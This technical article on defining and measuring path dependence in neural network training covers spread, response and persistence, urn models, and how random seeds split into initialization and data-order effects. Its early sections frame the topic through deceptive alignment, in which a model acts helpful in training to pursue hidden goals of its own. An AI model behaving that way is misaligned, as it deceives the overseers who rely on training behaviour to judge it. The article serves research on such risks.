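# Operational definitions of path dependence in neural network training

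## What a training run is, and what path dependence means

Path dependence in neural network training means that the finished model depends on how its training went as well as on the task and the data. In 2022 the phrase entered AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Several arguments in that field depend on whether repeating the same training, or running a slightly altered version, would produce the same kind of model. Researchers elsewhere in machine learning study much the same question under names such as "underspecification" and "training memory".

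### A training run

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To classify a picture, it takes in the pixel values and computes an answer that depends on the weights. Suppose a network is trained to sort pictures into two classes, and every training picture shows either a blue circle (class one) or a red square (class two). The network could sort them perfectly by colour alone or by shape alone, and its answers on the training pictures would be the same either way.

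Training starts from random weights, the initialization, and at that point the answers are guesses. The loss is a single number for how bad the answers are, compared with the correct ones. The computer works out the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight moves, and then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One step of this procedure, gradient descent, is

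θ_new = θ_old − η · g

where θ is the list of all the weights, g is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A run repeats the step thousands or millions of times.

Computing the gradient on the whole training set at every step would be slow, so the computer uses a small batch of examples, called a minibatch (128 pictures, say), and then moves on to the next batch. The order in which the examples appear is called the data order. It can matter because each step starts from the weights the last one left, and the gradient depends on those weights. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys the ways earlier parts of a run affect later ones. A step on batch A followed by one on batch B can produce different weights than B followed by A. Many training programs also keep running averages of past gradients, so the next step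 depends on more than the current weights and the current batch.

The computer derives its random choices from one number, the seed. The same seed gives the same initial weights and the same data order, and in principle the same model, though some hardware operations do not repeat exactly. Those small differences can matter. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that even extremely small perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. This sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on.

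The recipe is everything the developer chooses before the run except the random seed. It consists of the network's architecture, the data, the optimizer (the exact rule that turns gradients into steps), settings such as the learning rate, and the rule for when to stop. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds differ only by chance. During the run, developers usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints.

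After training, the network can be tested on new pictures. New blue circles and red squares are on-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the training pictures. A red circle is off-distribution. The network will still put it in one of the two classes, which shows whether it classifies by shape (class one) or by colour (class two).

### The 2022 definition

The colour-or-shape classifier comes from *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who published an edited transcript in August 2022. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal of its own. To judge how likely that is, Hubinger imagined two ways training might work, a "high path dependence world" and a "low path dependence world", and worked through the argument separately for each. Soon after, *Path dependence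 in ML inductive biases* (2022), a post by Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar, defined path dependence as "the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of the ..." and of its dynamics.

When path dependence is high, different training runs can end in very different models, depending on the route each takes through the space of possible networks. What a network learns first affects what it can learn later. If a colour detector forms early and already brings the loss close to zero, little gradient remains to build a shape detector. A small change to the procedure that lets the shape detector form first could then change how the finished network treats a red circle. To predict the result, one has to reason through the order in which the network learns things. High path dependence would have practical benefits, because developers could learn a good deal about the finished model by checking it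 halfway through training, and an early correction might last. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger pointed to copies of the language model BERT that generalized quite differently after further training on identical data, and to reinforcement learning (training by reward), where the same set-up can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

In the low path dependence picture, similar runs converge on essentially the same solution whatever happened early on. The data and some general bias of the training procedure, perhaps towards simple solutions, determine which solution that is. If the colour rule is the simpler one, every run ends with it, even if a shape detector formed early. A theorist can then ignore the training dynamics and predict the result by starting with a prior over possible models and updating it on the data. Two laboratories with roughly the same procedure would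 get roughly the same model, which is reassuring if the model is a good one. Early checks and corrections lose much of their value, since later changes can make the findings out of date and undo the corrections. Hubinger's evidence for this picture included grokking, in which a network fits its training examples for a long time without learning the general rule, and then learns it exactly. Hubinger also cited work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who compared how often gradient descent reaches a given solution with how often that solution appears among randomly drawn weights that perform well. The two frequencies were fairly close.

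Hubinger leaned slightly towards the low path dependence picture in the talk, while Hebbar and Hubinger mostly favor neither picture in their joint post. The two pictures aren't presented as exhaustive in either source. Asked about a third possibility, Hubinger described a run whose early stages predict its end, as in the high picture, and whose end matches that of similar runs, as in the low picture. Hebbar and Hubinger list eight strands of path dependence and acknowledge that they group them under one name because they "hypothesize without proof" that the strands occur together.

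### Why models that train alike may differ

Path dependence matters for alignment because of a distinction that *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) draws between what a system is optimized to do and what it optimizes for, if anything. Developers choose what the system is optimized to do when they choose the loss, but its learned objective, which is what it optimizes for, is whatever training happens to produce. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two match.

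Good performance in training does not show that they match. The colour network and the shape network have the same loss, and only the red circle distinguishes them. With more capable systems, the stakes are higher and the test is harder to run. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares the problem to hiring, and Hubinger retells the comparison. A child has inherited a large company and must choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, but others want control of the company for their own ends and have good reason to act helpful while the child is still choosing.

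When several models would do equally well on the training data, something other than the data must decide which one emerges. This is usually called inductive bias. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines inductive biases as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions networks discover, and treats architecture and initial weights as two such factors. If path dependence is high, the path training takes is another. Hubinger reported that the classifier always goes by colour. If training were this consistent in general, including in the goals models learn, developers could learn a model's tendencies once and rely on them in every later run.

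### Two blanks

The 2022 definition refers to a model's "behavior" and the "details" of training without specifying which behavior or which details. Readers of the post had trouble with this almost immediately.

One commenter under the post offered to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because results replicate so well. Another disagreed and described a small network, two layers of 500 units trained on toy data. When the network was trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on the size of the weights, and the penalty was then removed, it drew a different boundary between the classes than it did when trained without the penalty. The difference lasted at least 5,000 further steps. The commenter added that nearly every random start might lead to the same end state, with perhaps one exception in 10^15, and a simple intervention could still steer training to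 the exception. A reply granted that this was very probably true and said that the two sides had the same model in mind but used the phrase differently. To the replier, an end state that chance almost never reaches did not seem to count. The disagreement was therefore about whether path dependence includes differences produced by deliberate intervention or only those produced by chance.

Another comment in the same thread guessed "low path-dependence for loss, moderate-to-high for specific representations and behaviours". On this guess, the degree of path dependence depends on what one compares at the end of training, even if the same factor varies between runs in each comparison.

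Usage has not settled since. *Same features, different encodings*, a physics conference talk, compares two routes to learning a task, considering whether a network that groks it ends up like one that learns it steadily. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) uses "path dependence" for a property of a single run. It reconstructs the network's outputs from its successive updates in two ways, once evaluating each update's effect at the weights the run had reached by then, and once evaluating every effect at the initial weights. The gap between the two reconstructions is informative about that run, but it doesn't compare the run with any other.

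A claim of path dependence, in the sense that matters for alignment, must therefore name a pairing of one source and one outcome. The source is what varies between runs: the initialization, the data order, the settings, or an intervention partway through. The outcome is what one compares between the finished models: their loss, their predictions on familiar data, their behaviour off-distribution, their mechanism (the internal computation that produces the outputs), or their learned objective. For example, one could test the claim that a different data order changes how the network classifies red circles, but not the bare claim that training is path dependent, which names neither a source nor an outcome.

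The table pairs each of the four sources with each of the five outcomes. A classifier doesn't really have a goal, so the last column uses a hypothetical agent that is rewarded for reaching a blue circle in a maze. The empty cells correspond to similar questions.

| What varies | Loss | Predictions on familiar data | Off-distribution behaviour | Mechanism | Learned objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
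| Initialization | Do all starting weights lead to the same loss? | Do two networks misread the same blurry circles? | Does every network sort a red circle by colour? | | Do two agents seek the same thing in the maze? |
| Data order | | Does the order of the pictures decide which ones the network gets wrong? | | Do opposite orders build the same internal features? | |
| Settings | Does a higher learning rate end in a lower loss? | | Does a smaller minibatch favour shape over colour? | | |
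| Intervention during the run | | | Do a few red circles early on make the finished network go by shape? | Does the colour detector survive that lesson? | Does an early correction change what the agent seeks at the end? |

A seed normally fixes both the initial weights and the data order, so an experiment that changes only the seed varies the first two rows together and cannot separate their effects. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) falls in the predictions column because it measures how much language models with different seeds disagree about the next token (a word or piece of a word). Later in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again, but the smaller models' never did. The answer can therefore depend on model size even for a complete pairing.

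Whether training looks path dependent also depends on what is compared. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the reverse order, and both then went through the same further training on all ten. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the two networks came within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy, with both at 97% or better. These matched networks still disagreed on about 3% of test pictures. They also differed internally, averaging 0.139 on a score where zero means that two chosen layers represent the pictures alike. Comparing accuracy alone would have shown almost no path dependence, though these were tiny networks on an easy task.

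The three right-hand columns are the easiest to confuse. A network's answer to a red circle is behaviour, and it doesn't show which mechanism produced it. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes this point about tests that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, where a network that answers by texture may still encode shape in its intermediate layers.

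An agent's behaviour is also an uncertain guide to its objective. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the seed, and then gave each a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Most agents strongly preferred the gem to a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem. Colour mostly explains the choice of the green line, even though it looks like a preference for shape. An agent receives its image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. The agents that had learned to find the goal through the green channel apparently kept following green. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that training always settles on the same cue, since agents trained with the same recipe made different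 choices.

The bottom row also requires care about when to measure, because later training can erase the effect of early training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid artificial textures over photographs and varied how often the texture matched the correct label early in training. They then tested the networks on pictures where texture and object disagreed. Networks whose early textures had matched only 10% of the time, which is chance level with ten classes, named the object correctly in 30.5% of these pictures, compared with 8.8% for networks whose early textures had matched 75% of the time. After one more pass through data in which texture was a reliable shortcut, the first group's score fell to 4.7%, and the early training made hardly any difference.

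## Spread between runs, response to a change, and persistence over time

A claim of path dependence that names a source and an outcome can still be measured in three ways. Suppose the source is data order and the outcome is the network's answer about the red circle. To measure spread, a researcher could train many networks, each on differently shuffled data, and count how often the finished networks disagree about the circle. To measure response, the researcher could move one particular batch to the front and see whether the answer changes. To measure persistence, the researcher could inspect each network halfway through its run and see whether the inspection predicts the final answer. A training recipe can score high on one of these measures and zero on the others.

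### Three formulas

Spread is the average distance between the outcomes of two runs that share a recipe and differ only by chance:

spread = E[ d(Y_s, Y_s′) ]

Here s and s′ are two seeds chosen independently, Y_s is the outcome of the run with seed s, d is a distance between outcomes, and E is the average over all such pairs. For a yes/no outcome, d is 0 when the runs agree and 1 when they disagree. If a share p of runs end in "yes", two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 0 when all runs agree and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they split evenly. For a numerical outcome such as accuracy, d can be the absolute difference.

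Response belongs to one named change. It compares each run with a changed version of itself and averages the difference over seeds:

response = E[ Y_s(changed) − Y_s(unchanged) ]

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis define this quantity for training and call it the average treatment effect, the term used in medical trials. In one of their examples, the change is to clear the optimizer's running averages at a chosen point in the run. Another compares reshuffling the whole dataset on every pass to picking examples at random, with repeats allowed.

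*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses a related formula to measure the effect of the scale, or size, of the initial random weights. Its "initialization memory" is the highest average accuracy at any scale minus the lowest. The researchers trained a nine-layer image classifier on small photographs in ten classes, with 25 scales and ten seeds at each. Under plain gradient descent with a low learning rate, the network fitted more than 99.5% of the training pictures at every scale, but its accuracy on new pictures fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap was only 4.3 points. Raising the learning rate and adding a steady pull of the weights towards zero reduced the gap under plain gradient descent to 0.3 points.

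The formula averages over seeds before it compares scales, so it does not measure the spread between seeds. Ten seeds at one scale could end anywhere between 60% and 90%, and the score would still be zero if the averages matched across scales.

An average shift can also hide a large effect. Suppose half of all runs rely on colour and half on shape, and a change reverses every one of them. The split is still even, so the average response is zero. Averaging the distance between the two runs in each pair, one with the change and one without, would detect the effect and give 1 here. But this measure can also be large when a trivial disturbance sends runs to new random results. With an even split, that would change the answer in half the pairs. The average distance within pairs should therefore be compared with the spread between runs. In this example, chance alone would produce a distance of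 0.5, so a distance of 1 would indicate a real effect.

Persistence is how much a checkpoint reveals about the finished model:

persistence = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

C is whatever the researcher reads off the checkpoint. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the final outcome before the researcher looks, and H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a yes/no outcome,

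H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For numerical outcomes, the usual counterpart is explained variance, the fraction of the variance in outcomes across finished runs that predictions from the checkpoint account for.

*PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty language-model training runs, includes a test of this kind. The researchers used a statistical model to sort checkpoints into states, then tried to predict each run's final performance from the states it had passed through. They could identify underperforming seeds from whole runs, even across model sizes, but this doesn't show persistence because a whole run includes its end. They could not predict the final score accurately from only the first part of a run. Accurate predictions at that stage would allow developers to stop bad runs early. The failure is specific to that way of summarizing a checkpoint, and the weights themselves may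 hold information that the summary left out.

### Four imaginary recipes

A made-up example shows how much the three quantities can differ. A researcher uses four recipes to train the colour-or-shape classifier, and Y is 1 if the finished network sorts a red circle by colour and 0 if it sorts it by shape. The named change is a nudge, a brief alteration of the training 2% of the way through. The researcher inspects each network halfway through training by showing it a red circle.

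With the "nudgeable" recipe, 999 of every 1,000 seeds end with the colour rule. The nudge switches every run to the other rule, which the run then keeps. With the "late split" recipe, half the runs end with each rule, and chance determines which in the last 1% of training. The "early split" recipe also divides evenly, but chance determines the rule in the first 1% of training and nothing later changes it. With the "immovable" recipe, every run ends with the colour rule, with or without the nudge.

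| Recipe | Share going by colour, without and with the nudge | Spread | Response | Persistence at halfway | Most it could be, H(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudgeable | 99.9%, 0.1% | 0.002 | −0.998 | 0.011 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Late split | 50%, 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Early split | 50%, 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Immovable | 100%, 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

For the nudgeable recipe, the spread is 2 × 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.002, and the response is 0.001 − 0.999, or −0.998. Spread alone barely distinguishes this recipe from the immovable one. A researcher who trained twenty networks with the nudgeable recipe would have a 98% chance of seeing all twenty go by colour, and nothing in those results would suggest that a brief nudge could reverse them all.

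The two even splits have the same spread and response. The only difference is that inspecting a run halfway through reveals its final outcome under the early split but gives no information about it under the late split.

A persistence figure depends on which runs are in the sample. The halfway check on the nudgeable recipe predicts the final answer perfectly, yet it provides only 0.011 bits because there was so little uncertainty to remove. If the researcher nudged only half of the runs, the finished networks would divide evenly between colour and shape, and the same check would provide a full bit. In the immovable case, the figure is zero however early the colour rule appears, because the outcome never varies.

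An immovable recipe is also the hardest to establish in practice, because each experiment tests only one nudge and another might change the result. Even for a single nudge, failing to find a significant effect is weak evidence that there is none, since the experiment may have been too small. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend choosing in advance a margin that counts as negligible, and claiming "no material difference" only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it. A commenter under the 2022 post thought low path dependence was also hard to prove because one would have to show that two models are basically equivalent on basically all inputs.

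### One seed in 10^15

The disagreement under that post about whether a deliberate nudge counts concerns an extreme version of the nudgeable recipe, in which only one random start in 10^15 leads to a different end state. Picking out that start takes about 50 bits of information, since log₂(10^15) is about 49.8. The commenter who described the toy network argued that simple nudges can easily supply that much. The nudge in that network was a brief L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. The resulting boundary also differed from the one the network learned with the penalty on throughout.

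The replier accepted this but would not call it path dependence, because "on the distribution of the training process the path basically does not matter".

The spread is about 2 × 10^−15, and the response to the nudge is close to 1. The commenter was thinking of the response, and the replier was thinking of the spread.

The demonstration is good evidence of a response in one small network. The figure of one in 10^15 was only an illustration, and the demonstration does not support it. Confirming such a rarity directly with 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10^15 runs without an exception. The commenter plausibly claims that the penalty leads to a model that random starts would almost never produce, but nobody in the thread tested this by training many ordinary networks and looking for the same boundary.

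### Page's urns

Social scientists had argued over the phrase "path dependence" for years. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) complained that it had become "a trendy way to say that history matters" and proposed exact definitions, which he illustrated with coloured balls in an urn.

Page gives the example of petrol, steam and electric cars, which competed a century ago. Each became cheaper and more convenient as more people used it. Electric cars led at first, but most Americans lived in the countryside, where petrol was much easier to supply than electricity. Page thinks petrol would probably win almost every time if history ran again a million times, so this is probably not path dependence. That matches the replier's view, but Page's formal definition is more favourable to the commenter. He calls a process equilibrium-dependent if its long-run distribution of outcomes depends on past outcomes,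 and on a strict reading one exception in 10^15 is enough.

Page also separates dependence on which events happened from dependence on their order. He reserves "path dependence" for cases where order can matter and uses "phat dependence", an anagram, where only the set of events matters. His standard example of phat dependence is the Pólya urn, which starts with one maroon and one brown ball. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back along with another of the same colour. After three maroon draws and one brown, in any order, the urn holds four maroon balls and two brown, and the probabilities of later draws depend only on those counts.

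The Pólya urn is nevertheless very sensitive to its past by all three measures. The share of maroon balls converges to a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the final shares of two urns differ by a third on average. The first n draws account for n/(n + 2) of the variance in the final share, which is 83% after ten draws. Forcing the first draw to be maroon raises the expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3, while forcing the eleventh raises it only to 7/13, or about 0.54, because the urn then holds more balls. A process can therefore have large spread, strong persistence and greater sensitivity to early changes than to later ones even when order, in Page's sense, makes no difference.

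To show that order matters in training, an experiment must compare two runs that go through the same events in a different sequence. Mutlu's paired networks qualify because they learned the same digits in opposite orders. The L1 demonstration doesn't, because the nudged network went through 100 penalized steps that the ordinary one never had. A test for order could compare the nudged network with one that received the same 100 penalized steps at the end of training.

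The definition of equilibrium dependence distinguishes history's effect on the next outcome from its effect in the long run. In Page's "balancing process", each draw from an urn adds a ball of the opposite colour. Every draw depends on earlier ones, but the urn always approaches an even mixture. The early texture training in the study by Park and colleagues behaved somewhat like this, since one more pass through the data erased nearly all of its effect.

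Training runs are finite, so the closest one can come to testing whether an effect lasts indefinitely is to train for longer. Das and colleagues extended their low-learning-rate runs from 300 passes through the data to 5,000, and the accuracy gap between initial scales stayed essentially the same. Mutlu extended the shared final phase to 50,000 updates in five pairs of networks. At the end, their accuracies differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average, but the score for differences in how they represented the pictures was still 0.190. Such extensions can show that an effect has outlasted the training developers would normally do, but not that it would last forever.

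Jackson and Kollman (2012), in *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence*, sort processes by whether early conditions continue to matter, only recent history matters, or no history matters. The early split, late split and immovable recipes fit these descriptions well. The nudgeable recipe has no obvious place among them, because it is distinguished by its response to an intervention that an ordinary run never undergoes.

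### A run with no memory

In one sense no training run depends on its history at all. Many optimizers use momentum, a running average of past gradients that replaces the latest gradient in each step:

v_new = β · v_old + (1 − β) · g

Suppose two runs have identical weights and are about to process the same batch, which gives a gradient of 1 for some weight. If β is 0.9 and the running average v for that weight is 0 in one run and 10 in the other, the new averages are 0.1 and 9.1, so the second run moves the weight 91 times as far. This difference looks like an effect of the past if only the weights and the batch are recorded. Once v is also recorded, the earlier history adds no further information about the step, because v already contains everything from the past that affects it.

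Sevetlidis and Pavlidis generalize the point by saying that training has memory if the distribution of the next update, given the current weights and batch, still depends on the earlier history. But if the current state is defined to also include the optimizer's averages, the state of the random-number generator that orders the data, and any stored examples, the next update depends only on the current state, by construction. Whether training has memory is therefore always a matter of which variables the current state includes. With momentum, at least, a gradient's influence fades quickly, halving in about 7 steps when β is 0.9 and in about 69 when β is 0.99.

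Page faced the same difficulty. Any process stops depending on its history if its state is defined as the entire history so far, so he ruled out that definition by requiring a fixed, finite set of states. A training run meets this requirement without including its history in its state. Its full state is a fixed-length list of numbers stored to finite precision, so the set of possible states is finite, though extremely large.

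Runs of a memoryless process can still end differently. For example, the position and velocity of a marble rolling over hilly ground determine where it goes next, but the valley it ends in depends on where someone released it. Page cites a theorem under which certain memoryless processes always reach the same long-run distribution, wherever they start. The theorem requires that the rules never change and that every state can be reached from every other. Training usually fails the first condition because developers lower the learning rate on a schedule. Page also notes that when there are very many states, reaching the long run can take so long that the prediction is meaningless.

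Persistence also depends on what the researcher tracks. Under the late split recipe, the half-trained network's response to a red circle gives no information about the final network's response, so persistence is 0 bits. Someone who had the complete state, including that of the random-number generator, could run the rest of the training and see the final response, so persistence would be 1 bit. Researchers who report persistence should therefore state what they read from the checkpoint.

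### The eight strands

Hebbar and Hubinger broke path dependence into eight strands, labelled A to H. Most of them fall under one of the three quantities.

| Strand | What it asks | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| A. Variance across runs | How different are the finished models from different seeds? | Spread |
| B. Sensitivity to small changes in the set-up | Would two laboratories with the same broad approach get similar models? | Response |
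| C. Distinct clusters | Do the differences form a few groups or a continuous range? | The shape of the spread |
| D. Stability of clusters | Does a run join a group early and stay, even after a small push? | Persistence and response |
| E. Predictive power of the mid-training model | Can a halfway inspection reveal how this run will end? | Persistence |
| F. Sensitivity to early interventions | How far does an early correction move the result? | Response |
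| G. Survival of circuits | Do the parts of the network that form early last to the end? | Persistence, with mechanism as the outcome |
| H. Closed-form inductive bias | Can one tell which of two finished models is likelier without tracing how training would build them? | None of the three |

Strand C shows that the average distance between networks can be the same whether their scores form two clusters or a continuous range. If half the networks sort 25% of red circles by colour and the other half sort 75% by colour, two networks picked at random differ by 25 percentage points on average. The average difference is also 25 points if the scores are spread evenly between 12.5% and 87.5%. A developer could test a new network once to learn which cluster it belongs to in the first case, but the second case has no distinct kinds of network to identify.

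Strand D predicts that the response depends on the size of the push. The effect of a small push fades as training returns the network to its original cluster, while a push above some threshold moves it permanently to the other cluster. An experiment with only one small push would therefore find no lasting response, but this would not show that larger pushes do nothing.

Strand H is about how theorists can make predictions. Suppose a closed form, based only on the finished models, could give the probability of each. It might give the colour rule and the shape rule 50% each, which is the largest possible spread, so large spread is not evidence against a closed form. But if teaching shape before colour changes the odds, that response is evidence against it, because a formula that leaves out the order of learning must be wrong for at least one of the two orders.

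### Do the quantities rise and fall together?

Grouping the strands under one name makes most sense if they tend to occur together. Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish consistency over time, where the middle of a run is a good guide to its end, from consistency between runs, where another run with slightly different settings is a good guide. The second kind combines low spread with low response. Using a single scale from low to high path dependence means assuming that the two kinds are anti-correlated, which Hebbar and Hubinger left open. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Hubinger had already allowed that both could hold at once.

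The relationship between consistency across runs and consistency over time depends partly on how the latter is measured. If it is measured as the bits of information a checkpoint gives about the final outcome Y, the formula itself produces some anti-correlation, because when all runs end alike, H(Y) is zero and a checkpoint can add no information. An alternative is to count how often a checkpoint already gives the final answer. Under the immovable recipe, this could be 100% if every network classifies by colour from the start, in which case both kinds of consistency hold, as Hubinger allowed. It could also be 0% if every network classifies by shape until late in training and then switches to colour. Only this second case matches the original picture of low path dependence.

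The experimental evidence mostly goes against the anti-correlation. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports experiments on language models trained on data that fit two rules, one based on the grammatical structure of a sentence and one on the order of its words. Training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences were consistent both across seeds and during training. On unfamiliar sentences, seeds differed: some runs settled on one of the two rules, while others kept swinging between them. The researchers measured the swings by testing each network every 2,000 steps and adding up the changes in accuracy between consecutive tests. The swinging runs had neither kind of consistency, since neither another seed nor an earlier checkpoint was a good guide to their final behaviour.

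Depth has a similar effect in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), where networks could satisfy the training data by checking either that two symbols occur equally often or that they are properly nested. Deeper networks varied more between runs in their final accuracy on unfamiliar sequences, and also varied more during training. If consistency between runs and consistency over time were anti-correlated, one would expect the networks with more spread between runs to be steadier over time. The comparison is only suggestive, because a network can fluctuate a lot and still return to where it was. Networks that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after they had mastered the familiar sequences, so the value of a checkpoint would also depend on when it was taken.

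Hebbar and Hubinger conjecture more broadly that a "General factor of path dependence" exists across tasks, architectures and strands. They describe it as a principal component, the weighted combination of several measurements that captures the most variation in them. Any set of measurements has one, so its existence alone would not be evidence for the conjecture. If seven strands were unrelated, the leading component would still capture about a seventh of the variation. The conjecture would be interesting only if the component captured much more than that, and if spread, response and persistence all rose with it.

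*Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) reports that sensitivity to the seed depends heavily on the settings and appears early in training. It suggests comparing a few seeds early on to judge a setting with little compute. If that works, recipes with more early spread also tend to have more final spread. Predicting how one particular run will end is a different problem, which *PolyPythias* could not solve from partial runs. A recipe can be recognizably erratic from the start even when nobody can predict which of its runs will turn out badly.

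Other findings make a strong general factor look less likely. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) describes models that learn to generate data obeying a parity rule, which concerns whether a count is odd or even. With groups of four, the models learned the rule at nearly the same time whatever the seed. With groups of six, near the limit of what the models could learn, two of three runs of one architecture learned it after about 100,000 steps, while the third fell short and memorized more of its training examples. An earlier phase of training, in which the models stopped producing invalid output, was comparatively stable across seeds. The same runs therefore varied little in one outcome and a lot in another, and a modest change to the task was enough to produce the larger spread. Three runs per setting are too few to estimate the odds of success, but they show that success varied.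 The early phase is also a poor predictor of which runs will fail, because it looks much the same in all of them.

These counterexamples don't refute a statistical tendency. Each study covers one or two strands in a narrow setting, whereas a proper test would measure several strands on the same large collection of recipes. The depth result suggests that spread might rise from recipe to recipe while persistence falls. That is a risk for the conjecture, because a leading component could then be large without being path dependence as Hebbar and Hubinger defined it.

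The results of Das and colleagues are also evidence against treating path dependence as a general property of neural networks. With the same architecture and data, raising the learning rate and pulling the weights towards zero cut the effect of the initial scale from about 26 points to 0.3. A commenter on the 2022 post had expected something like this, and suggested asking about particular training processes instead of which "world" we live in. Hubinger agreed that path dependence probably varies between training processes, and added that this variation is "an important intervention point".

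## Varying the random seed: initialization and data order

Training one recipe with many seeds shows how much the runs vary, but not which random choices cause the variation, because one seed controls several of them at once. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these choices since at least 2019, and their results at first seemed to contradict each other.

### What one number controls

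Besides the initial weights and the data order, the seed often controls data augmentation and dropout. For image data, augmentation usually means flipping or cropping the images at random during training. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step.

Fixing the random seed does not remove all randomness from training. Graphics processors run faster when they can add numbers in any order, and a different order gives slightly different rounding. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. Developers can turn this behaviour off, but doing so reduced speed by about 15% in the software library that Summers and Dinneen tested.

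A seed can also control fewer sources of randomness than its user thinks. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, reports the spread over three seeds but discloses that a flaw in its training program kept the seed from controlling the data shuffling. The seed set the initial weights and the dropout, but all three runs saw the examples in the same order. The paper argues that the reported spread is still a lower bound, since shuffling would "if anything" widen it. How much it would widen depends on how the sources of randomness combine.

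### Taking a seed apart

One method is to give each source of randomness its own seed and vary one seed while fixing the others. To isolate initialization, Summers and Dinneen would train 100 networks with initialization seeds 1 to 100, keeping the shuffling seed at 1 and running the hardware in its repeatable mode.

The other method is a crossed design, in which the researcher trains one network for each combination of, say, ten initializations and ten data orders. This takes 100 runs, but the researcher can then check whether an initialization that does well with one data order also does well with the others.

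*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) used the fix-all-but-one method on a small image classifier, with separate seeds for initialization, data order and augmentation, and 4,000 runs per condition. Jordan expected each source to contribute part of the variance, so that fixing two of the three would reduce it.

In short training this happened. After 4 passes through the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points when everything varied and 0.38 when only the initialization did. After 64 passes the figures were 0.160 and 0.158, a difference well within sampling error. Varying only the data order, or only the augmentation, also produced about the full spread. (Jordan attributes most of this spread in accuracy to the limited size of the test set.)

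The three sources cannot be making independent contributions of equal size, because the variances of independent contributions add, and each source alone would then have given a standard deviation of 0.160/√3, or about 0.092. The variances do not add even for the shortest training. After a single pass, each source alone produced 25% to 40% less variance than all three together, so the three separate variances sum to roughly twice the variance from all three together.

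### Why the parts do not add up

A made-up version of the colour-or-shape classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose initializations come in two equally common types, A and B, data orders come in two equally common types, C and D, and the finished network's rule depends on the combination:

| | Order of type C | Order of type D |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization of type A | Colour | Shape |
| Initialization of type B | Shape | Colour |

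Half the networks classify by colour and half by shape, whether the researcher varies only the initialization, only the data order, or both. All three experiments give the maximum spread of 0.5, yet the researcher cannot predict the outcome better than chance from the initialization alone.

In general, when initialization and data order are the only two sources, the variance of an outcome Y splits into three terms:

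Var(Y) = V_init + V_order + V_both

V_init is the variance across initializations after averaging each one's results over all data orders, and V_order is the variance across data orders after averaging each one's results over all initializations. V_both is the rest of the total variance, which depends on the particular combination of initialization and order. On average, varying the initialization under a fixed order gives V_init + V_both, and varying the order under a fixed initialization gives V_order + V_both. The two experiments therefore count V_both twice, so their results add up to more than the total variance whenever V_both is above zero.

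So the share of the spread due to initialization can reasonably be defined as either V_init / total or (V_init + V_both) / total. In the table above, these are 0% and 100%, and when they differ that much, neither is a useful measure of initialization's share.

The formula also shows when the lower bound in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* holds. Averaged over many data orders, fixing the order cannot increase the variance, so the bound holds on average, but it may not hold for the one order that the three runs shared. If V_both makes up nearly all the variance, reshuffling the data for each run would barely increase the reported spread.

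### A single bit

V_both could dominate if training amplifies any small difference until the runs differ as much as two runs of that recipe ever do. The source of the difference would then hardly matter.

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier in fully repeatable mode, then trained it again after changing one first-layer weight by a single bit, the smallest change the computer could represent. In one example, the weight went from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. Training ended with two different networks, both about 90% accurate.

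Repeating this 100 times gave nearly the same spread as any other source:

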